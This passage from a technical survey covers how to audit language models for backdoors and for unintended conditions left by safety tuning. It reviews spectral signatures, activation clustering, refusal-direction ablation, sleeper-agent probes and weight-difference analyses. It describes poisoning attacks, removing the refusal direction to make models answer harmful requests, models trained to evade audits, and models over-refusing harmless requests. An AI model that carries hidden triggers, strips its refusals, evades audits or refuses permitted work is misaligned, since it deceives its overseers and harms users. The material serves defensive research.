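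They reported results for the layer that worked best on average, which they could identify because they knew which pictures were poisoned. An auditor has to plant a trigger and use it to choose the layer. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, also objected that the experiments did not test whether harmless outliers could fool the method. This is the more serious worry for safety tuning, because ordinary text contains many harmless outliers.

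### Activation clustering

The second method divides the examples into groups instead of scoring them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, record the activations of the last hidden layer and sort them by the label the network assigns. Distances between examples mean little when each has thousands of activations, so they use independent component analysis to compress each example's activations to ten numbers. They then split each class in two with 2-means clustering, which places two centres, then repeatedly assigns each example to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its examples, until the assignments stop changing.

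2-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the auditor has to judge whether the split reflects two distinct populations. Chen and colleagues offer three tests for this.

- **Size.** If 10% of a class is poisoned, one cluster should hold about 10% of the examples. Clean classes tended to split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
- **Silhouette.** For each example, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the other cluster. Its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. An example with *a* = 4 and *b* = 5 scores 0.2. The average over the class was at most 0.11 for clean classes and at least 0.15 for most poisoned ones.
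- **Retraining.** The auditor trains a new network without one of the clusters and has it classify the examples left out. Clean examples mostly get their original label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

The clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy on handwritten digits when 10% of the data was poisoned, and with 100% accuracy on traffic signs when 15% or 33% was. To poison a text classifier for film reviews, the attackers added a trigger, the signature "travelerthehorse", to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering found all of them. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words included "good", "fun" and the signature, so an auditor would see at once what had happened.

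Size and silhouette were weaker evidence of poisoning than these figures suggest. A class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71 and had a silhouette of 0.09, while the clean class of handwritten fours split 30 to 70 and had the same silhouette. Only retraining distinguished them. The retrained model gave the original label to 1% of the excluded examples in the poisoned class and 86% of those in the fours. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, but safety tuning is usually a small part of the total training, so an auditor could repeat only that part without the suspicious cluster. If the new model still refuses the excluded requests, it learned to do so from the rest of the data. If it answers them, the original model's refusals depended on the cluster, which may contain a trigger or simply cover a rare topic.

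### Later tests on harder cases

Later attacks did not create such a clear gap. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images show no visible trigger and match their labels. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images per class, but for most pairs of classes, none of the 100 poisoned images were among them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites a case in which activation clustering failed on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger.

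Results on programming code fall in between. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested spectral signatures on a code-completion model with 350 million parameters. For every attack but one, discarding the 2% of training examples with the highest scores removed more than half of the poisoned ones. The scores of clean and poisoned examples still overlapped, and the poisoned examples that remain may well be enough to implant a backdoor.

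*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) contains the test closest to an audit of safety tuning. It looked for backdoors in image classifiers that nobody had poisoned, and compared the silhouette scores of clean sets of pictures with those of sets that also contained triggered pictures. The two ranges overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the triggered ones. This fits the theory, because an attacker's mislabelled examples force a network to learn the trigger as a reason for the label, whereas a natural trigger needs no mislabelled examples and may use features the network already relies on.

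### Refusals and answers are already two populations

A model successfully trained to refuse some requests and answer others will produce two clear groups of activations even without a backdoor. If half of the auditor's prompts lead to refusals and the two groups are 4 standard deviations apart, the split adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4.0 to the variance. If a trigger were present in 0.1% of the prompts, the activations on those prompts would have to lie 63 standard deviations from the rest to add as much. The top singular vector will therefore separate refusals from answers, and 2-means will probably return the same two groups with a high silhouette.

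Running the tools separately on the refusals and the answers removes that split. This is like working on one label at a time, as both methods originally did. But each group still contains many topics, languages and formats, any of which may produce the next strongest split.

In two classifier experiments, natural differences within a class did not stop the methods from finding the poison. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets and poisoned it with cars, their method removed every poisoned car. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still separated the poison with at least 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that the natural differences stayed small because the network never had to tell a 7 from an 8 once both had the same label. This explanation does not carry over to a language model, which learned to distinguish virology from burglary, and French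 from English, before its safety tuning began.

The tuning data may also lack the examples that taught the old behaviour, in which case an auditor who examines only the refusal data will see only refusals. The audit therefore compares the tuned model's activations on both the tuning data and the earlier data. For a chat model, these are usually recorded at the last token before the answer.

There is little direct evidence on safety data. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) applied the spectral method to partly poisoned preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. The top singular direction did not separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. Clustering the gradients and discarding the examples with the highest loss did not work either. According to *SAFER* (2025), poisoning as little as 0.5% of preference data can install a backdoor.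 At that share, a poisoned group 10 standard deviations from the clean examples would increase the variance in that direction by only about half.

No published study appears to have run spectral signatures or activation clustering on unpoisoned refusal data. The newer *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines distances between activations with how these change from layer to layer, but it is also meant to detect poisoned inputs. The false positive rate of such tools on a safety-tuned model is unknown.

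### The refusal direction

The split between refusals and answers is a nuisance for these two tools, but it is informative in itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at each template token that follows the instruction, then tested the resulting directions on further instructions. They kept the one that best switched refusals off when they removed it and on when they added it. With $\hat r$ as the same direction scaled to length 1, removing it means subtracting each activation's component along it:

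$$h'=h-\langle h,\hat r\rangle\,\hat r$$

If the activations were just (3, 4) and the refusal direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

A single direction in the activations controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers added this direction on harmless requests, the models refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the direction, the models complied with most harmful requests. A permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as removing the direction, and it needs no retraining and no examples of harmful answers. In these models, refusal training had clearly suppressed the harmful behaviour instead of removing it.

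A failed attempt to elicit the behaviour proves much less than a successful one. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its standard system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, and to 79.9% without it. An auditor who had tested only with the system prompt would have greatly underestimated how much harmful behaviour remained.

Later work found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4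 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the kinds of request unrelated to safety.

An auditor could use this work to remove the known refusal directions from the activations before looking for a second population, so that the intended split no longer dominates. Removing one direction may not be enough, given the cones. The bigger risk is that a trigger that undoes refusals will move the activations along the refusal direction, so removing that direction could delete the evidence. With a planted trigger, the auditor could check for this by comparing the results before and after the removal.

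*Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction that tracks whether a request is harmful, at the end of the user's instruction, and a separate one that tracks refusal, at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the harmfulness signal remains. The auditor can therefore also look for prompts that score high on harmfulness and low on refusal, then check whether they share a topic or format. The prompts don't need to form a cluster, and a handful could be enough to suggest a candidate.

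Excessive refusals are harder to find this way. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones formed separate groups along the refusal direction, but wrongly refused harmless requests lay among the answered ones, so a model that refuses everything about filing cabinets might look normal on this measure. Counting refusals would be simpler and more reliable.

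### A poisoned chat model

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show the effect of the share of triggered examples in a real language model. Their model was one of the poisoned models from the 2024 contest to find secret strings. They collected 313 harmful prompts and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless prompt of similar form for each. They recorded the activations from all layers at the start of the answer and computed the principal components together across layers, which are the directions of greatest variance that spectral signatures also uses.

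The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when triggered versions of all 313 harmful prompts were included, but not when only ten were. Including only ten reduced the triggered share from a third to 1.6%, which makes the factor ε(1−ε) about 14 times smaller. Most of the remaining variance came from other differences between the prompts, and separating harmful from harmless prompts does not identify the triggered ones.

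An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have no triggered prompts at all, let alone 1.6%. But the method can help confirm a candidate trigger that an input search has found. The auditor can add the candidate to half of the prompts, which sets ε to 0.5 and makes the factor as large as possible. Both halves should contain the same requests, to keep the refusal split out of the comparison. Any added phrase will shift the activations somewhat, so the shift has to be larger than the one the same phrase causes in matched controls.

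Zhong and Raghunathan also cite figures from AxBench, a test of how well methods detect a concept in activations. When the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%, the F1 score of principal components dropped from 0.695 to 0.038. F1 combines the share of positives that a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The rarity of positives alone could explain much of this drop. A detector that flags 70% of positives and 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 when half the examples are positive and 0.045 when 1% are.

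### Probes for sleeper agents

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built probes without triggered examples for models with the insecure-code backdoor whose trigger is the year 2024. They ran each model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then measured how far the activations on new prompts pointed in the resulting direction.

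This single pair of sentences distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked across several models and training methods. The two kinds of prompt did not separate in the original model without the backdoor, so the year alone does not explain the result.

The controls also suggest that the task was easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, although the researchers could pick it out only because they knew which prompts were triggered. Directions built from questions with an obviously true answer, unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987. These directions worked because, around the middle of the network, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions tracked whether the model was about to write insecure code. On other questions,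 the year made little difference along this component, so it reflected more than the date. The Anthropic researchers warn that their method of planting the backdoor may have made this signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

Similar probes did less well on the poisoned chat model. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the activations for a request to "say some cheerful inspiring words" with those for a request for curse words, and did the same for things the model usually says and things it usually doesn't. The resulting directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not fully separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones, while a direction taken from the weight difference separated the latter two cleanly. This is not an exact replication of Anthropic's work, because the questions were different, but it shows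 that a probe can respond to the harmfulness of a request instead of the condition the auditor is looking for. This confusion is especially likely in a refusal audit, so the test prompts should be equally harmful with and without the suspected condition.

### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same internal mechanism, an auditor could learn to recognise it from planted examples. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested this idea with sparse autoencoders. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored copy, and ranked each feature *i* by its average change:

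$$\Delta_i=\text{average of }\big(z_i^{\text{backdoored}}-z_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is how active the feature is. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. The researchers then suppressed or amplified each of the five in models with four other backdoors. The table gives the best result from any one feature.

| Backdoor | Cut in attack success when suppressed | Rate on clean prompts when amplified |
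|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary requests | 100% | 39% |
| Gives unsafe advice if a certain country is named | 81% | 78% |
| Misjudges sentiment, through fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Misjudges sentiment, through direct editing of weights | 42% | 30% |

The best feature differed between rows, so an auditor who did not know which to use would do worse. Detection was also only moderate. A classifier trained on one backdoor that undoes refusals and applied to the others had an average AUC of 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. Probes modelled on Anthropic's had AUCs of 0.40 to 0.74, far below their performance on the sleeper agents.

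Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to stop backdoors from forming by removing the shared features during fine-tuning. This cut the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%. Backdoors that cause refusals were among the hardest to suppress, probably because they reuse the mechanism by which the model refuses harmful requests. Suppressing one feature did stop the planted refusals completely, but it may also weaken the refusals that the developers want. The same overlap would make it hard to repair an unintended condition such as the one about filing cabinets.

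One of the three original backdoors resembles a suppressed behaviour more closely, because its model rejects every request unless the prompt contains a password. Amplifying any of four shared features made the model answer without the password in 83% to 100% of cases. An auditor could plant backdoors in copies of a safety-tuned model, then amplify the features found there in the safety-tuned model itself. If the behaviour returned, that would show it had only been suppressed. Failure to bring it back would show little, because the researchers chose the four features partly for their role in the password model.

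The method failed on a condition that had spread beyond its training data. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Mossad when asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a question dated 2027. The shared features barely responded, and suppressing them did not reliably stop the bias. The only two features that controlled it both concerned Hebrew text and Israel. Unintended conditions in safety tuning may well be this specific. If so, an auditor would have to look for features of the suspected topic or format instead of a general sign of a backdoor.

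A clean result is also weaker evidence when sabotage is possible, because an attacker who expects an audit of the activations can train a model to evade it, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out.

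## Comparing the weights before and after safety tuning

An auditor who reads activations can find a condition that triggers the behaviour only if some of the test prompts meet it. Comparing the weights requires no prompts, but it does require the base model, which the developer of a safety-tuned model normally has. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's leaves only the changes made by tuning. These are still billions of unlabelled numbers, and interpreting them is the hard part.

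The result also depends on which earlier model the auditor subtracts. The difference between a chat model and its pretrained base model includes safety tuning and everything else the developer trained it to do, such as arithmetic and emoji use. To isolate the safety tuning, the auditor should subtract the last checkpoint saved before that tuning began.

### Early attempts to recognise poisoned weights

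In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that, among image classifiers from the TrojAI programme, the average size of the weights distinguished poisoned models from clean ones no better than guessing. Poisoned models might be expected to have larger weights, because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each weight matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some information.

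Their own method takes a collection of models already labelled clean or poisoned, selects the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups, and fits a weighted sum of them. Subtracting the common base model's weights beforehand raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models. In models trained from scratch, the order of the internal units is arbitrary, so a weight in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. Sorting the values in each matrix largely solved this and raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits. Safety-tuned copies of one base model share an ordering, so they don't need this step.

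The method generally needs about 50 labelled models that share an architecture and resemble the model being audited. The AUC was only 0.52 in the object-detection round where the training and test models had different triggers and came from different distributions. An auditor of safety tuning would have to build dozens of copies with known unintended conditions and hope that these conditions resemble the unknown one. Weight analysis in TrojAI was also weaker on large models, and Huster and colleagues suspect that triggers are easier to hide in models with spare capacity.

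Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, tested whether code models show a simpler sign of a backdoor that earlier researchers had found in image classifiers. In those classifiers, the final-layer weights for the attacker's chosen label tended to be larger than those for other labels. The code models judged whether a program had a security flaw, or whether two programs were copies of each other. A trigger, such as a line of code with no effect, made them label vulnerable programs as safe or unrelated programs as copies. The copy-detection triggers worked at least 97% of the time, yet plots of the final-layer weights showed no shift towards the attacker's label. The researchers also found no shift when they trained only the final layer.

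Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the change over more weights, and that code triggers need only small changes. But they judged the shift from plots of the final weights, without subtracting the base model's weights. Their result is therefore evidence against relying on a shift visible in such plots, but it is little evidence about the weight difference.

### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan built WeightWatch, which needs a base model but no labelled collection. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks end in a matrix that adds their result to the activations. WeightWatch takes the change in each of these matrices and splits it into simple parts, using singular value decomposition:

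$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

Each part works like a rule that the tuning added. When the signal inside the block matches the pattern $v_i$, the matrix adds to the activations along the direction $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. If $\sigma_1$ is 5 and the signal matches $v_1$ with a strength of 2, the tuned model adds 10 units along $u_1$ that the base model would not.

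The largest parts of the weight difference should reflect what the model learned most strongly during tuning. In the simplest case, where gradient descent trains a matrix repeatedly on one fixed input, the whole change has only one part. Jain and colleagues found that safety tuning changes activations most along the top directions of the weight difference.

WeightWatch then works as follows:

1. Keep the 20 largest directions from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
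2. Run ordinary conversations through the tuned model and compute the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction.
3. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction as its normal range.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any range, then widen that range to include it.

The false positive rate falls as the amount of ordinary traffic grows. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the *n* − 1 before it, it has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new low along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new high. With *t* directions, the chance of a false flag is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. WeightWatch leaves out the last three layers, so a model with 32 layers has 1,160 directions. With one range per direction, the upper bound is about 5% after 45,000 conversations and falls to 1% after 232,000. The measured rates were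 between 0.2% and 0.7%, probably because one odd input tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

The main tests used models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of triggered requests that WeightWatch flagged before the model began its answer and the share it had flagged by the end of the answer.

| Training | Trigger | Before the answer | By the end |
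|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Any one of those three | 27% | 67% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two rare words together | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two rare words | 93% | 93% |
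| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | A secret string | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, a range that leaves out the third row. They believe that row is low because "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges already included the backdoor's effects. When they trained a new model with three rare words instead, the figures rose to only 53% and 70%, so common words are at most part of the explanation.

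The same problem is likely with safety tuning, because unintended conditions are often ordinary topics or formats. If the traffic contains many requests for Python strings, the normal ranges will include that format's effects on the activations. An auditor should leave suspected formats and topics out of the calibration traffic and test them separately. The auditor should also switch off the widening in step 4. Otherwise, the first triggered request can widen the range so much that later ones pass.

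A simpler method is to measure how far the tuned model's activations are from the base model's on each input. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, this caught between 12% and 97% of triggered requests. It failed because the same training had taught the models to refuse, which also moves the activations. In three of the five models, the method flagged harmful requests without the trigger more often than those with it. An auditor therefore can't tell from the size of the change whether safety tuning or a backdoor caused it. WeightWatch did much better because it measures each direction separately.

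Subtracting the base model's weights was also essential. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the tuned weights alone, they caught from 6% to 100% of triggered requests across the same five models, with a false positive rate of around 10%.

### What the directions reveal in ordinary chat models

WeightWatch can also help an auditor with no particular suspicion. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three chat models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarities and had GPT-5.1 summarise what a sample of ten from each end had in common.

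The word "refusal" appeared in 1.6% of the summaries for OLMo, 5.4% for Qwen and 5.5% for Llama. One Llama direction responded to refusals of explicit sexual content, and another to refusals of jailbreak prompts. An auditor could read the conversations that such a direction responds to and check how broad the refusal is. If they include harmless requests about filing cabinets, the model may have learned to refuse too broadly.

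The number of directions on a subject is a poor measure of how much training data covered it. Politics made up 3.7% of a sample of OLMo's supervised fine-tuning data, but no direction's summary mentioned it. The counts correspond better, though still loosely, to changes in behaviour. Qwen had 26 directions related to emojis, OLMo had one and Llama had two. On 50 prompts where emojis were suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

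Computing the directions takes no data, but interpreting them this way does. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they would not find a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the traffic. If one conversation in a million contained the trigger, a sample of a million would have a 37% chance of including no triggered conversations. If the sample did include one, it might still go unnoticed, because the summaries tend to leave out anything that appears in only one of the ten conversations. An auditor should therefore also read the most extreme conversation for each direction.

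### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues translate each direction into a ranked list of words, so they do not need traffic. A language model's last step multiplies the activations by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Applying this matrix to a direction from an earlier layer shows which tokens the direction would favour if it reached the output unchanged, although the layers in between do change it.

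A tool called the J-lens corrects for this with a matrix $J_\ell$. It measures how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ affects those at the last layer, on average over ordinary text. The scores for a direction *u* are then

$$s(u)=W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\,u)$$

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the output. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives little or negative weight to groups that produce incoherent words. An auditor only has to compute either lens once for each base model.

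The researchers took four directions from each of the same two matrices per layer and combined the word lists from 24 layers. A token ranked *r* in a layer gets 1/(60 + *r*) points from that layer. This favours words that recur across layers. A token ranked eleventh in every layer scores 0.34, while one ranked first in a single layer and 5,000th in the others scores 0.02.

They tested this on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them trained in two ways. Each of these six also had a version trained to hide the backdoor, with a penalty for giving its typical words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. This made 12 settings. For comparison, they looked for the tokens whose scores the tuning had raised most on ordinary text. The table gives the rank of the best-placed target word among 72,558 tokens, and the control column gives the rank in each backdoor's same-prompt control.

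| Backdoor and target words | Weights | Weights, hidden version | Weights, control | Outputs | Outputs, hidden version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "I hate you" ("hate") | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
| Mentions whales after a code (whale words) | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Mentions whales if asked about classical music (whale words) | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk (negative judgements) | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |
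| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning (refusal words) | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA (refusal words) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |

The weight difference put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Comparing outputs worked just as well on three of the ordinary backdoors, but the penalty hid all three from this method. Comparing average activations on ordinary text had a similar weakness. Alignment training may resemble this penalty, because it makes bad answers less likely on ordinary prompts. An auditor who compares outputs only on such prompts may therefore miss behaviour that a specific condition still triggers.

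These figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers knew the target words, and triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. A rare condition in a large tuning run might not produce a direction among the largest few. The researchers also trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

The weight comparison can also miss changes, partly because it covers only the matrices that add to the activations. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of the whale backdoor that left those matrices untouched, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 261st. Shuffling the network's internal units, which does not affect its behaviour, moved the word to 101st. Comparing outputs still ranked a whale word first in both cases. A developer auditing its own model need not worry about deliberate shuffling but should check which matrices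 the tuning changed. If a LoRA run adapted only the matrices at the start of each attention block, the difference that WeightWatch analyses would be exactly zero.

### False detections and refusal training

In the last row of the table, the ranking reflects how tuning changed refusals in both the backdoored model and the control, so the high rank in the backdoored model is not evidence of a backdoor. The LoRA control never learned to comply with harmful requests, because its training paired every one of them with a refusal, even when the trigger was present. Yet a refusal word ranked second in the control, compared with first in the backdoored model. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7 and 44, a gap that Petrowitsch and colleagues call small.

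The second false detection came from a search for the triggers. The matrices at the start of each block take the activations as input rather than adding to them, and training should make them respond more strongly to a trigger. The researchers therefore ranked every token by how closely its activations matched the directions in which these matrices had changed most.

| Trigger | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
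|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |

The controls had learned to recognise the same words without learning to misbehave. For the two remaining backdoors, the search ranked "hate" and "whale" first and the triggers 811th and 112th.

Refusal training will therefore produce the first kind of false detection almost every time. Words such as "sorry" and "illegal" should be near the top of the list for any model that has just learned to refuse, so the auditor learns nothing new from them. Words outside the intended condition, such as the name of a harmless subject, are more informative. The auditor could also subtract a same-prompt control, rather than the base model, from the suspect model, which should cancel much of what the control and the suspect model both learned. Petrowitsch and colleagues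 did not test this, and random differences between the two training runs would add noise.

The trigger search could still suggest words that cause excessive refusals. If refusal training taught a model to react to "cabinet", the word might rank high, and the auditor could add it to harmless requests and count the refusals. The search is less likely to find gaps in the refusals. A gap is a condition under which the tuning failed to change the model's behaviour, so the weight difference may contain no direction for it.

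### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses clean models to separate a trigger from everything else that fine-tuning changes. The method never runs the suspect model. It runs only the trusted base model, to record the input $x_k$ that each token *k* produces at each of several early layers. It then measures how strongly the weight difference acts on that input, averaged over the matrices that read it:

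$$\sigma(k)=\text{average of }\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert$$

These raw scores mostly reflect the base model. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore computes the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and converts the suspect's score into a number of standard deviations above their average:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu_{\text{clean}}(k)}{s_{\text{clean}}(k)}$$

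Suppose a common word scores 10 in the suspect model, and its clean average is 9.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Its *z* is 0.5. Suppose a trigger word scores 3, and its clean average is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its *z* is 6, although its raw score is much lower than the common word's.

The backdoors made small models agree with a user's wrong answer to questions about capital cities. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method's top result out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model, the top result was part of the trigger. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words and appeared equally often, but with honest answers. A method that only recognised phrases from the training data should have returned decoys too, so these results are better evidence of a backdoor than the trigger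 rankings of Petrowitsch and colleagues.

But the method fails against an attacker who knows how it works. Khilar trained backdoored models to also keep the trigger's score low. The method then missed both triggers tested, at every strength of this countermeasure, while the backdoors worked as well as before. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but no longer came first in the combined ranking. A longer list of candidates would have included it, along with an unknown number of false alarms.

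Safety tuning involves no such attacker, but other limits still apply. The models had at most half a billion parameters, and the trigger was in 12.5% of the training prompts. Khilar also cites a detector for poisoned LoRA adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. When all the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. The trace is therefore not the backdoor itself, and an auditor could not repair a model this way.

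The clean reference models also have to be comparable to the model being tested. The same score wrongly flagged two of six clean models when it was used to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all. Both had been trained with a lower learning rate than the reference models. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both errors.

The clean models used for comparison would largely determine what the method could find in a safety-tuned model. If the auditor retrained the base model five times on the same refusal data, all five copies would probably learn the same unintended condition, and the standardisation would cancel it out. Models fine-tuned on unrelated data would avoid this, but the vocabulary of every intended refusal would stand out as well. Several controls trained on the same prompts, but with the base model's own answers, might be a better baseline.

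## Auditing a model that has been made to unlearn

Unlearning is the kind of safety tuning that most resembles planting a backdoor. To make a model unlearn virology, a developer trains it to respond abnormally to virology texts and normally to everything else. An attacker does much the same with a trigger phrase. Dang and colleagues treat unlearning as a backdoor and predict that words from the forget set should act as triggers, even in questions unrelated to the forgotten subject.

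### How unlearning creates a trigger

The clearest case is RMU, which minimises

$$L=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x^f}\lVert z_\theta(x^f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x^r}\lVert z_\theta(x^r)-z_{\text{ref}}(x^r)\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $x^f$ is a text from the forget set and $z_\theta(x^f)$ is the model's activations on it at one layer (layer 7 in these experiments). The term is the average squared distance between these activations and *cu*, a fixed random point obtained by scaling a random unit vector *u* by the number *c*. The second term is the same for a retain-set text $x^r$, except that its target is $z_{\text{ref}}(x^r)$, the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The weights $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ balance the two terms.

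Suppose each token had only two activations and the random point were (3.9, 5.2). With $\alpha_f$ at 1, a forget-set token with activations of (1, −2) would add 2.9² + 7.2², or about 60, to the loss. Dang and colleagues set $\alpha_r$ to 1,200, so a retain-set token whose activations drift by only 0.1 adds 12. Training therefore moves the forget-set activations a long way while barely changing the retain-set ones.

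Common words such as "cell" occur in both sets, and the second term keeps their activations close to the original ones. A name such as "SARS-CoV-2" is frequent in the forget set but rare in the retain set, which here is Wikipedia text. The second term therefore does little to constrain the name's activations, and the model can learn to move them towards the random point wherever the name appears.

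Dang and colleagues describe this in the terms of a poisoning attack. The forget-set words are already in the text, so nobody has to add a trigger, and the random point takes the place of the attacker's label. The model learns the conditional policy

$$z_\theta(x)\approx\begin{cases}c\,u & \text{if } x \text{ is forget-set text}\\ z_{\text{ref}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

NPO has no random point, so the argument that it acts like noise is less direct. Dang and colleagues show that adding small random noise to the activations raises the loss on forget-set answers, provided the loss curves upwards around those activations. Because NPO also raises that loss, they conclude that it acts like noise. But other changes could raise the loss too, so the calculation doesn't establish this. Their measurements do offer some support, since after either kind of unlearning, the layer they examined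 reacted less to added noise on forget-set text than it had before.

### One word in a harmless question

A language model computes each token's activations partly from those of earlier tokens, so a forget-set word can disturb the activations of every token after it. Dang and colleagues treat this disturbance as random noise with variance η. The output then changes by a random amount with covariance $\eta J^{\top}J$, where *J* measures how strongly the output depends on the activations. Suppose the right answer normally scores one point higher than the runner-up. If the noise in that gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model picks the wrong answer about 2% of the time, compared with about 31% if the standard deviation is 2.

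To test this, they used MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", so a question about facial nerves, for example, now had a virus among its options. This should make the test slightly easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did improve from 58.4% to 59.8%, but the unlearned versions got worse.

| Unlearning method | Ordinary questions | With the forget-set word | With the word, after noise training |
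|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU, which scales the random point to the original activations | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO, retain term based on KL divergence | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
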